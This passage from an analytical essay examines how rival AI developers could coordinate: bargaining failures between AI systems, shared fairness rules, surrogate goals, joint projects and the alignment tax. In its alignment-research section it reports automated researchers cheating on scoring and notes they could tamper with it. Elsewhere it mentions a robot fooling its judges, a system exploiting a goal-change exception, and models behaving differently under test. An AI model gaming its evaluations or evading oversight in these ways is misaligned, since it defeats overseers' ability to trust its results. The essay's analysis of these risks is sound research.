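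But similar training doesn't reliably produce similar behavior. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate in Affonso's games fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. The rate for Google's models rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent over several generations. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that even closely related versions of a model can produce very different group behavior. Even changing the order in which Bin Tareaf listed two possible actions reduced one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

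Even exact copies of an AI system can fail to coordinate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of GPT-5.6 played several games with one another and scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in three of them, where 1 is the best joint outcome. One of the three was a version of the concert game. Two copies have the same idea of fairness, but they end up at different concerts if each chooses its own favorite or each chooses the other's.

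Users can also make the systems less alike. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents usually coordinated well in a repeated version of the concert game, but much less well when instructed to be selfish. Two governments might start with almost identical models and still instruct them to defend different interests regardless of the consequences.

### Whether a conflict can stay limited

Torges also considers the objection that systems could fight a limited conflict and then return to negotiations. A small loss would show each side that the other means what it says, so they could settle before doing serious damage. Yao and colleagues' results give this some support. After a round in which both models got nothing, 83.3 percent of the following rounds produced a positive score.

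Some models are less forgiving. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 percent of the time in the round after its opponent cooperated, but only 0.3 percent of the time in the round after a betrayal. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5 percent of betrayals. If two unforgiving systems disagree about what counts as a betrayal, as the agents in the coin game did, one misunderstanding could start a long series of reprisals.

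*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Repeating a game with the same partner encouraged cooperation, but much of this effect disappeared when partners varied. Contracts and trusted mediators worked best. This fits Fearon's theory, since a binding contract removes the fear that the other side will break its promise. But the systems would still have to agree on the contract's terms.

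Torges replies that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could make it impossible to recover from a first conflict. Recovery is easy in an experiment, where a model that loses a round loses only some points and its partner is unharmed. But a cyberattack that shut down a rival's power grid might provoke a response before anyone could talk.

Researchers could test his argument more closely by having the best models from different developers divide something to which they have unequal claims, in a game that ends permanently if either side refuses. They could compare mixed pairs with pairs of the same model, then repeat the test after instructing each side to protect its own developer's interests. If mixed pairs reached agreement at least as often as same-model pairs, there would be much less reason to blame separate development for the danger.

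## Making AI systems compatible, or building one together

If separate training can leave AI systems with clashing ideas of fairness, developers could try to prevent the clash before their systems meet. They could keep separate systems but match the features that matter in bargaining, or they could build one system together. Either way, rivals have to agree on something that may favor one of them. Torges argues that developers can agree more easily today than their systems could later, because the developers don't yet know which agreement would favor whom.

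### What developers do not know yet

In the power station example, one rule divides the energy equally and the other divides it in proportion to payment. Suppose the developers choose a rule years before they know who will pay more. If each has an even chance of paying 60 percent or 40 percent, the payment rule gives each 50 units on average, the same as an equal split. Neither has a reason to prefer one rule, but both would lose if their systems followed different rules and ended up in conflict. Once A's developer knows that it will pay 60 percent, the payment rule gives it 10 units more than an equal split and gives B's developer 10 fewer, so the two developers prefer different rules.

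Partial ignorance also helps. If A's developer is 80 percent sure that it will pay the larger share, it expects 56 units from a division based on payment. It could gain 6 units over an equal division by holding out for this rule, but if that led to conflict, it would lose 40 units instead of receiving 50.

Torges adds that people tend to fear losses and to be fairly insensitive to scale, so human negotiators may care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting a larger share of something vast. They also don't know the full range of possible deals. He cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators in this position explore the options together, while those who know exactly what they could win tend to stick to their positions. Negotiators who explore may miss a deal that would have been better for both sides, but they are less likely to end in a stalemate.

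The argument is plausible, but some of this ignorance is already disappearing. A developer with far more chips than its rivals can guess that dividing by investment would favor it. Developers can also ask their own AI systems which rule would favor them, and the answers will improve. Ignorance can also weaken the motive to agree, because a developer that can't foresee how its systems will bargain may not see why it needs a rule. Torges supports his claim with theory, not with evidence from negotiations between developers.

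More capable systems will probably negotiate better than today's. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied supply contracts, more capable models realized more of the possible gain and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. But finding a profitable deal is a different problem from deciding whose idea of fairness applies, and a better negotiator may also be better at holding out for better terms. If developers want to benefit from their ignorance, they should agree on general rules early.

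### Features that developers could match

Developers can't simply set a model's bargaining rule, because training leaves it spread across the model's weights. They can match the things that shape it. Torges gives several examples:

- Guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on how their models should behave. They could add the same passage on high-stakes bargaining, for instance that a model should never be the first to threaten, and should consult people before it takes an irreversible step.
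- Instructions for human trainers. Developers could use one manual that explains when to approve of a system's behavior in a negotiation.
- Rewards. Developers could train their systems to maximize the same measure of joint welfare, such as Nash's product, and agree on how the systems should recognize and punish cheating.
- Procedures. In collaborative game specification, each system reports how it sees the dispute, including what each side wants and can do. The systems combine the reports by a method that their developers chose beforehand, then apply an agreed rule to the result.

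Developers could most easily agree on a shared passage in their models' guidelines, but two models may interpret the same sentence differently, and a user may tell a model to ignore it. A shared procedure is more precise, but each system would still have an incentive to misreport its preferences.

Instructions seem to affect whether language models reach agreement. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), simulated drivers reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials, generally more often with fairness-oriented objectives than when both drivers were aggressive. Escalation occurred in every failed negotiation but in only 2.7 percent of successful ones. According to the study, escalation may have been a symptom of failure rather than its cause. The experiment compares fair objectives with aggressive ones, so it can't show whether two systems do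 better with the same fairness rule than with two different ones.

Stastny and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The simple learning agents they trained cooperated much better when they shared an idea of fairness. The researchers also built agents with a list of acceptable fairness rules. When one of these agents saw its partner following a different rule, it picked again from its list, and it punished only real cheating. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no rule in common. Developers therefore may not need to agree on one best rule, as long as each system accepts at least one rule that the others also accept. However, these agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the rule-switching procedure by hand.

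Current standards for communication between AI agents don't address this problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents discover what other agents can do, exchange messages and keep track of shared tasks. Two systems can use these standards to exchange offers and replies, but the standards don't define a fair offer or a credible threat. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a framework for negotiation on top of both protocols, in which agents take turns making offers, but two agents using it can still each insist on 60 percent.

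A common bargaining standard could also harm customers, because AI systems that can easily agree with one another may be better able to keep prices high. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting the standard to threats and disputes that could do serious damage.

### Training and testing systems together

Developers could also have their systems interact with each other before release, in shared training environments or tournaments, as Torges suggests. If a system receives less reward whenever a negotiation fails, it should learn to reach agreements with other developers' systems as well as with copies of itself.

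Joint training is most promising if developers have already agreed on a common reward, or at least on a heavy penalty for conflict. Otherwise, a system rewarded only for its own share may learn to exploit a rival's system, and the rival's developer will then make its next version less likely to concede.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has long run tournaments between negotiating programs with hand-written strategies, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* uses it as a model for testing language models. Such a contest should record more than total points, because *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that similar totals can come from very different behavior. Language models accepted most offers, while agents that used Bayesian methods to calculate their best move often refused. Two systems with the same average score could therefore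 differ greatly in how likely they are to reject a final offer in a crisis.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If two systems end up in conflict in one of every 1,000 disputes, 100 trials have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, and it takes about 3,000 trials to raise that chance to 95 percent. With five developers, there are ten pairs to test, and every new model has to be tested against four rivals. Simulating the disputes makes this many trials practical, but a system may behave differently if it recognizes that the dispute is a test.

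A stricter rule would require each new system to pass a test against existing ones in a sealed environment before release. Later systems would adapt to the first. Torges warns that this could make the race worse, since the first developer to release a system could choose the bargaining rule that suits it best. A shared training environment that every developer joins at the same time would avoid this problem, though a developer that is ahead would have less reason to join.

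### Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Even well-matched systems may sometimes fail to agree, so developers could also make failure less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to negotiators' instructions that leave no side worse off, however the negotiators would have behaved without the change.

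In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can demand the desert by sending an army, or refrain and use the army only for defense:

| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country could also do without an army and send only its leader to press its demand. By default neither does, because an armed neighbor would invade, giving the invader 5 and the victim −5. If both are unarmed and both demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1.

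The two parliaments now instruct their commissions to choose only between the unarmed options, but to score a clash of unarmed demands at −3, as if it were war. The commissions work with the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. Each country's average payoff therefore rises by four times the probability that both demand. If each commission demands with a probability of 1/4, which is stable in this game, both do so in one case out of 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

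The commissions have to treat the harmless clash as a disaster because, if they went by the true payoffs, both would always demand the desert, and a country that would have won all of it might now get only half the benefit. With the artificial penalty, neither country has to guess how the negotiation would have gone or give up any bargaining power. AI systems might achieve something similar by simulating a war and accepting the result, an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda. The loser would have to hand over real territory because of a simulation, so this works only if both systems can bind themselves in advance.

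A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob's AI agent could care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. For this to work, Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. She also needs a reason to prefer that threat, which Bob could give her by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the threat of advertisements.

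*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. It used 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Training it on suitable examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate requests, in which the model first checked whether a threat was about burning money, then translated it into the normal threat, and finally answered the translation without seeing the original.

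The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations without threats, the rate at which models chose to prevent money from burning changed by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the trained models. The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only let them give in or refuse. Newer models would probably follow the instructions more reliably. But no second agent chose which threat to make, so the experiment doesn't show that a real opponent would switch to the harmless threat.

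Safe Pareto improvements also require a less harmful way to act out the conflict, and there isn't always one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider a version in which one driver gains more from winning than the other. Most earlier methods offer no improvement here beyond agreeing on a single outcome, which the drivers may be unable to do. If the drivers can also promise each other payments, a modest improvement exists, in which the first driver loses 6 points in a crash instead of 9 and the second still loses 9.

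When several improvements are possible, the two sides may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments make improvements possible in more games but also tend to make this choice harder, because the sides can also argue about money. This disagreement brings back the original bargaining problem, although failing to agree would only leave them where they started.

A party may also refuse because it expects others to demand more once conflict is less harmful, just as people with insurance may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but careless early choices could prevent this. For example, two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent before either can see what the other has done. Even a sensible safety rule, such as a developer forbidding its system to change its values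 without human approval, could stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve it.

The center suggests an exception for this case and considers the added risk minimal. That seems too optimistic, because a misaligned system could use the exception as an excuse to change its goals. Developers could avoid the problem by choosing and testing the surrogate goal themselves before deployment.

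### Building one system

A joint system would remove the need for bargaining between the partners' separate systems. Torges tends to prefer it for this reason and because it would end the race between the partners. It would require an agreement about whose goals the system serves when the partners disagree, and it would concentrate power in whoever controls it. Partners who pool their researchers might also advance faster than either would alone.

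The best-known promise of this type is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which commits OpenAI to assist, rather than compete with, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

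The promise appears to stand, but OpenAI now gives it little prominence. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for another project, and concluded that the company would no longer do so. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause unchanged. The promise would be hard to enforce because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to success. The two leading developers are also level on some measures, so each can claim that the other is not ahead.

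Other proposals involve governments. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy and two colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop advanced AI while its member states banned such work everywhere else. Many people call less restrictive plans a "CERN for AI", after the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. A shared laboratory without a ban would leave competing systems in place. For example, if two of five developers merged, the number of pairs that could come into conflict would fall from ten to six, and only a merger of all five would reduce it to zero.

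CERN is an imperfect precedent for a joint AI project. According to Torges, European countries founded it because none could afford the equipment alone and all wanted to keep their physicists from leaving. NASA likewise needed foreign money and Russian experience for the International Space Station, and Britain and France shared the high cost of the Concorde airliner. The leading AI developers have less need to share costs because they can still raise enormous sums on their own.

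The Quebec Agreement of 1943 is closer in subject, since it joined the British and American projects to build an atomic bomb. Britain could not build one alone during the war, and the American government thought British scientists could help. The partners were allies against a common enemy, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of their exchange of nuclear information. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An AI project might break up in the same way, leaving each partner with a system based on the joint work.

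Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects mainly to solve a coordination problem. Rivals have usually preferred agreements and technical standards. Developers might still merge to share rising costs, with the side benefit of avoiding conflict between their systems.

### The costs of each agreement

To compare the two options, Torges uses the economic theory of transaction costs, which are the costs of making and keeping an agreement:

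| | Compatible systems | Joint system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding partners | Cheap, since the few developers know one another | The same |
| Bargaining | Difficult technical standards | Difficult decisions about ownership, control and goals |
| Enforcement | Low | High, because former rivals have to work as one organization |
| Adding a developer | It adopts the existing standard | The partners renegotiate shares and control |

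These drawbacks favor compatible systems over a joint one, especially if there are many developers. Torges expects a joint system mainly if there are few developers, none is a state project, and all care a great deal about the long-term stakes. National projects would be much more reluctant to merge. The American and Chinese governments have not even agreed to limit the pace of AI development, so a joint system seems far out of reach for now.

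If one developer is clearly ahead in the race, the others can see which bargaining rule its system follows and adapt, because even a rule they dislike is better for them than conflict. In a close race, each developer may settle on its rule before seeing the others'. A merger is then more attractive because it also ends the race, but negotiating one could take more time than they have. They could agree much sooner on a common passage for their guidelines.

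Frequent releases give developers several chances to correct a mismatch. If this year's systems waste money in failed negotiations, next year's can use a better rule before anyone gives them control of weapons. But frequent releases can also encourage a developer to hold out, accepting some failed deals now in the hope that its rivals will adopt its preferred rule in their next version.

### Which agreements enforce themselves

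Once two systems follow the same bargaining rule, neither developer gains by changing its own system alone. Similarly, where everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left mainly endangers himself. In the power station example, each system gets 50 units if both divide equally. If A's developer secretly switches its system to dividing by payment, A's system demands 60, B's system refuses, and A's developer loses 40 units instead of receiving 50.

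A developer can gain by secretly breaking an agreement on speed, and it gains more the longer its rival fails to notice. Secretly changing a bargaining rule has no such advantage, because the change helps only if the other side gives way. An agreement on speed can hold without inspections if both developers think racing is so dangerous that even an undetected lead is not worth having, but they may disagree about how dangerous it is.

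Developers can sometimes cheat on compatibility too. If B's developer builds a flexible system that adapts to any reasonable rule, A's developer can gain by building one that does not adapt. Agreements to limit the damage are even more vulnerable to cheating. In the desert example, a country that secretly keeps its army while its neighbor sends only a leader gets 5, and the neighbor gets −5. Each country would therefore want proof that the other had disarmed before giving its own commission the new instructions.

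## What coordination adds to technical work, and what it costs

Developers that agree on a bargaining rule still have to know how to train a system to follow it, and developers that agree to slow down gain only time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. Coordination makes developers more willing to accept the safety tax, while technical work reduces it. According to the EA Forum's summary of Christiano, researchers can reduce the tax by advancing types of AI that are already easy to align or by making existing types easier to align.

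markovial and Dakara note that the alignment tax can lie anywhere between two extremes. At one extreme, the tax is zero, so a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and needs no agreement to do so. At the other, aligning a system destroys all its performance, and the only safe agreement is not to build it.

### A method that costs three months

Suppose a new alignment method delays a release by three months. Each month of waiting costs a developer $100 million in sales. If any rival doesn't wait, each waiting developer also loses customers worth another $100 million a month. Three developers value the method differently because they disagree about the danger. The table gives their net gains in millions of dollars, not counting customers they win from others:

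| Developer | Value of the method | Three months, waiting alone | Three months, common rule | One week, waiting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 100 | 400 | 654 |
| B | 500 | −100 | 200 | 454 |
| C | 200 | −400 | −100 | 154 |

Without a rule, only A waits, and B and C each gain about $150 million from the customers A loses. A rule that binds all three cuts the tax from $600 million to $300 million. B then gains $200 million, more than it would get by taking A's customers. But C loses $100 million, so it won't join voluntarily. If A and B wait without C, their customers switch to C, and B does better by dropping out.

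A could pay C to join. The rule makes A $300 million better off than waiting alone, and C would need $250 million to make up for its loss. But the developers would have to agree on the payment and explain it to an antitrust court, while a law could bind C without a payment.

If researchers shorten the delay to one week, a developer that waits alone loses only about $46 million, so all three adopt the method without an agreement. That includes C, which a common rule could only have forced to adopt it. Such a rule would save each developer another $23 million, which might not cover the cost of negotiating it and checking compliance.

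A fourth developer that sees almost no danger might value the method at $10 million and still refuse it. If its system could harm everyone, the others would need a rule requiring the method, but a government could impose a $23 million cost much more easily than a $300 million one. The developers also can't know beforehand whether researchers will find the one-week version in time.

### A tax that changes as AI improves

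The tax may also change over time. *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems with a lasting solution, such as errors in noisy signals, from problems such as computer security, where new technology keeps creating new weaknesses. Many problems have features of both and need a large effort at first, then a smaller one indefinitely. According to the essay, the tax for AI will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

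If the spending needed for safety peaked, the timing of an agreement would matter. Suppose safety requires spending equal to 5 percent of capability spending in most years, but 40 percent during a two-year peak. A permanent agreement to spend 10 percent would fall far short during the peak and require more than necessary the rest of the time. Developers could instead prepare a strict agreement for the peak and let it expire afterwards. Technical work could lower the peak, but nobody knows how high it will be or whether developers will recognize it when they reach it.

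Some alignment work may have a negative tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 is far more useful, as well as better aligned, than its base model. Developers don't need an agreement to do work that attracts customers. But customers can't easily tell whether a system would deceive its developer in a rare situation, as they can with whether it follows instructions. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* advises governments and foundations to favor alignment work that mainly reduces large-scale risks, because companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful.

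### AI systems that do alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some of the strongest recent evidence that research can lower the alignment tax. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to instructions hidden in documents.

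For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper and submitted its code to a monitor. The researcher then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The researchers could read one another's results but were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or train on test data.

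The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

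For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. By contrast, gains from improving a model on only one test did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so a full 48-hour search by five of them costs about $960, plus the computing power for training.

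The comparison favors the AI systems because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 scored methods and so partly reflects luck. Two of the three authors also work at Anthropic, which sells the model they used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not direct. They propose that people choose the tests, AI systems find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

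A smaller experiment is closer to what developers would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used only 2,400 examples, brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same type of audit whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

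For known failures like these, the tax may be approaching the one-week case. This doesn't extend to failures that nobody has thought to test for, because an automated researcher then has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, and that testing for these takes much longer. Alignment could then fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get. The team also caught automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but a more determined cheat might interfere with the scoring itself.

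The study also provides weak evidence that sharing results helps. When the researchers working on sycophancy could no longer read one another's results, their improvement fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent of the possible maximum. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

### More safety work or more time

Scores on sycophancy tests can't be converted into a chance of catastrophe. Gan's model of three racing developers makes that comparison possible, though only under its own assumptions:

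| Change, applied to all three developers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 25 percent of computing power for safety instead of 5 | 53.6% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 44% |
| Common rule on speed, with at most 12 months' delay | 47% |
| The same 12-month delay and 25 percent for safety | About 16% |
| Common rule on speed, no limit on the delay | 5.8% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay, and 25 percent for safety | 4.1% |

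Gan reports all of these results except the 16 percent, which follows from his formulas. Requiring a 25 percent share for safety is a form of coordination, since somebody has to make every developer comply. The row in which safety research becomes twice as productive comes closest to representing a technical breakthrough.

Several assumptions explain why more safety work achieves so much less than an unlimited rule on speed. When racing developers have 25 percent of their computing power reserved for safety, they raise the share they use for capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent, the most they still can. Gan's formulas imply that if they kept that share at 50 percent, the risk would fall to about 46 percent instead of 53.6 percent.

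In the model, safety research also has diminishing returns to computing power. Half of the original progress needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power developers provide. Five times as much computing power therefore speeds up learning by only about 60 percent.

The largest difference is how long the takeoff period lasts. Each unit of safety knowledge cuts the remaining danger by about 63 percent, and this knowledge grows every month. Racing developers that devote 25 percent to safety reach the end of the period after about 16 months with 2.2 units. Under the unlimited rule, developers devote only 5 percent to safety but continue for 69 months and accumulate 5.9 units. The model also penalizes waiting very little, because it discounts future profits only slightly and leaves out what customers lose by getting better AI later.

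With a more realistic limit of 12 months, the advantage of slowing down mostly disappears. The delay reduces the risk somewhat more than the larger safety share does, but less than doubling the productivity of safety research would. Combining the delay with the larger share reduces the risk much more than either does alone, because developers learn faster and have longer to learn. The model therefore supports doing both much more strongly than it supports choosing coordination over research.

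### What each remedy can do without the other

**Alignment failure.** A ban on dangerous systems could prevent alignment failures without any research, but only if it bound everyone forever. A shorter agreement only postpones the danger unless researchers use the time to learn how to make such systems safe. Technical work can make a system safe without an agreement, but a developer that finds the method too expensive may still release an unsafe system.

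Malevolent control is harder to address through alignment, because alignment can make a system more useful to whoever seizes it. *alignment is not all you need* suggests that alignment might help against misuse if the most capable models had safeguards that nobody could remove. Coordination can raise minimum security across developers, but only with protections that engineers know how to build.

One developer can reduce the risk of **bargaining failure** by making its system more flexible or giving it a surrogate goal, but a rival might then build a stubborn system to exploit it. Coordination can add the most here because compatibility depends on at least two systems. But two developers that agree to the same fairness rule gain little if their systems ignore it in a crisis, and only technical work can make the systems follow it reliably.

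### Whether solving alignment would be enough

Researchers disagree about how much danger would remain if every system served its owner faithfully. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or system being the cause. In one, automated companies trade with each other until their network needs nothing from companies outside it. Competitive pressure to produce keeps this process going.

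According to a summary that an *AI alignment reading group* quotes, Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic because it does not depend much on which agents carry out which parts. Replacing one ruthless company would not help if another took over its role. He gives wars and economies as obvious examples and wants more research on the types of process that AI could make possible.

Christiano replied in the comments that aligning each system well with its own user would basically resolve the problems in these stories. An aligned company could be just as automated and efficient as the others and could join the same trade network. He asked where such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. In his view, the stories end badly because people accept worse alignment in return for other advantages, and better alignment methods would reduce how much of those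 advantages they have to give up to get good alignment.

This is a good answer to stories in which companies escape their owners' control, but it is weaker when obedient systems harm other people. Suppose 100 automated companies can each save $10 million by dumping waste that does $50 million of damage, spread equally over their 100 owners. Each owner saves $10 million and bears only $0.5 million of the damage their company does, so an obedient system dumps the waste. If all 100 do this, each owner saves $10 million and loses $50 million, even if every system is perfectly aligned with its owner.

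However, pollution is an old problem, and owners with honest and capable AI advisers might agree on a rule sooner than people do today. Christiano thinks coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination among people, so he generally prefers improving existing institutions to studying how AI agents learn to play games with one another. Critch sees more value in technical tools for cooperation, such as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

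Critch agreed that both alignment and cooperation are necessary. He still disagrees with Christiano about when companies consider a system reliable enough to use. Critch expects them to deploy it once it serves their own stakeholders in competition, even if it is not yet reliable enough for a world full of such systems. Critch and Christiano left this question open, partly because companies keep much of the evidence confidential.

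OpenAI's failure to use its own monitoring software before the attack on Hugging Face partly fits Critch's view. But it may have been an oversight that had little to do with competition, and OpenAI could have fixed it without an agreement with its rivals.

### What coordination costs

An agreement to slow down can protect established companies and concentrate power. It also delays any benefits from the technology. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine. With about eight billion people alive, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.0125 percentage points. But if the feared disaster would kill one million people, the delay would have to reduce its probability from 100% to zero just to break even. People who agree on how likely a disaster is may therefore still disagree about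 a pause because they differ on how many people it would kill.

Developers can reduce this drawback by limiting only the most capable new systems and continuing to improve medical tools that don't need them. Gan notes that his common rule moves computing power from capability research to customers, who could use existing AI systems more while they waited for better ones. His model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall.

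A careful developer can also lose its lead to a careless one that stays outside the agreement. At the strength of competition used in Gan's model, a developer six months ahead of a single rival has a 61 percent chance of winning the race, compared with 50 percent if they are level. Suppose the winner's system decides everyone's fate, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe is 20 percent if the careful developer wins and 60 percent if the careless one does. The overall risk is then about 36 percent with the lead and 40 percent without it. Using the entire lead for safety work lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the careful developer's own risk from 20 percent to about 11 percent or less. This problem disappears if the agreement also binds the careless developer, so it is mainly an argument against agreements that leave careless developers out.

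Coordination also takes people away from research. If a developer has 200 safety researchers and 20 of them spend a year on joint standards and inspections, it loses 10 percent of that year's safety work. An agreement that gives everyone about six extra weeks of research makes up for this. Lawyers and officials, who would not otherwise be doing alignment research, also do much of the negotiating. Christiano still expects general improvements in coordination to do less for alignment, per unit of effort, than alignment research, though he values them because they help with many other problems.

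A more serious drawback is that joint testing can give false reassurance. Suppose a new system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and careful limits on its use would prevent half of the resulting disasters. The chance of a disaster is then 10 percent. A joint test that catches 60 percent of dangerous systems would reduce it to 4 percent if the limits stayed in place. But if everyone treats a pass as proof of safety and drops the limits, the chance is 8 percent, and two-thirds of the test's benefit is lost.

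Technical work can mislead people in the same way. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes a robot trained to grasp an object that instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled its human judges. Fixing today's visible failures can also hide the need for better methods later. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly in public, although existing training methods could probably have made it less blatantly misaligned. The paper suggests that this public failure may have been good for the world, because it drew attention to alignment without doing much harm, and the methods that could have reduced it might not work on more capable systems.

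An agreement can create the same false confidence if a government sees that companies have hired auditors and concludes that it no longer needs a law. The paper recommends that outside auditors look for hidden problems, and that developers say whether a safety method is likely to work on more capable systems. Because tests can miss problems, it also recommends that developers keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a system after release, which they lose if they publish the weights.
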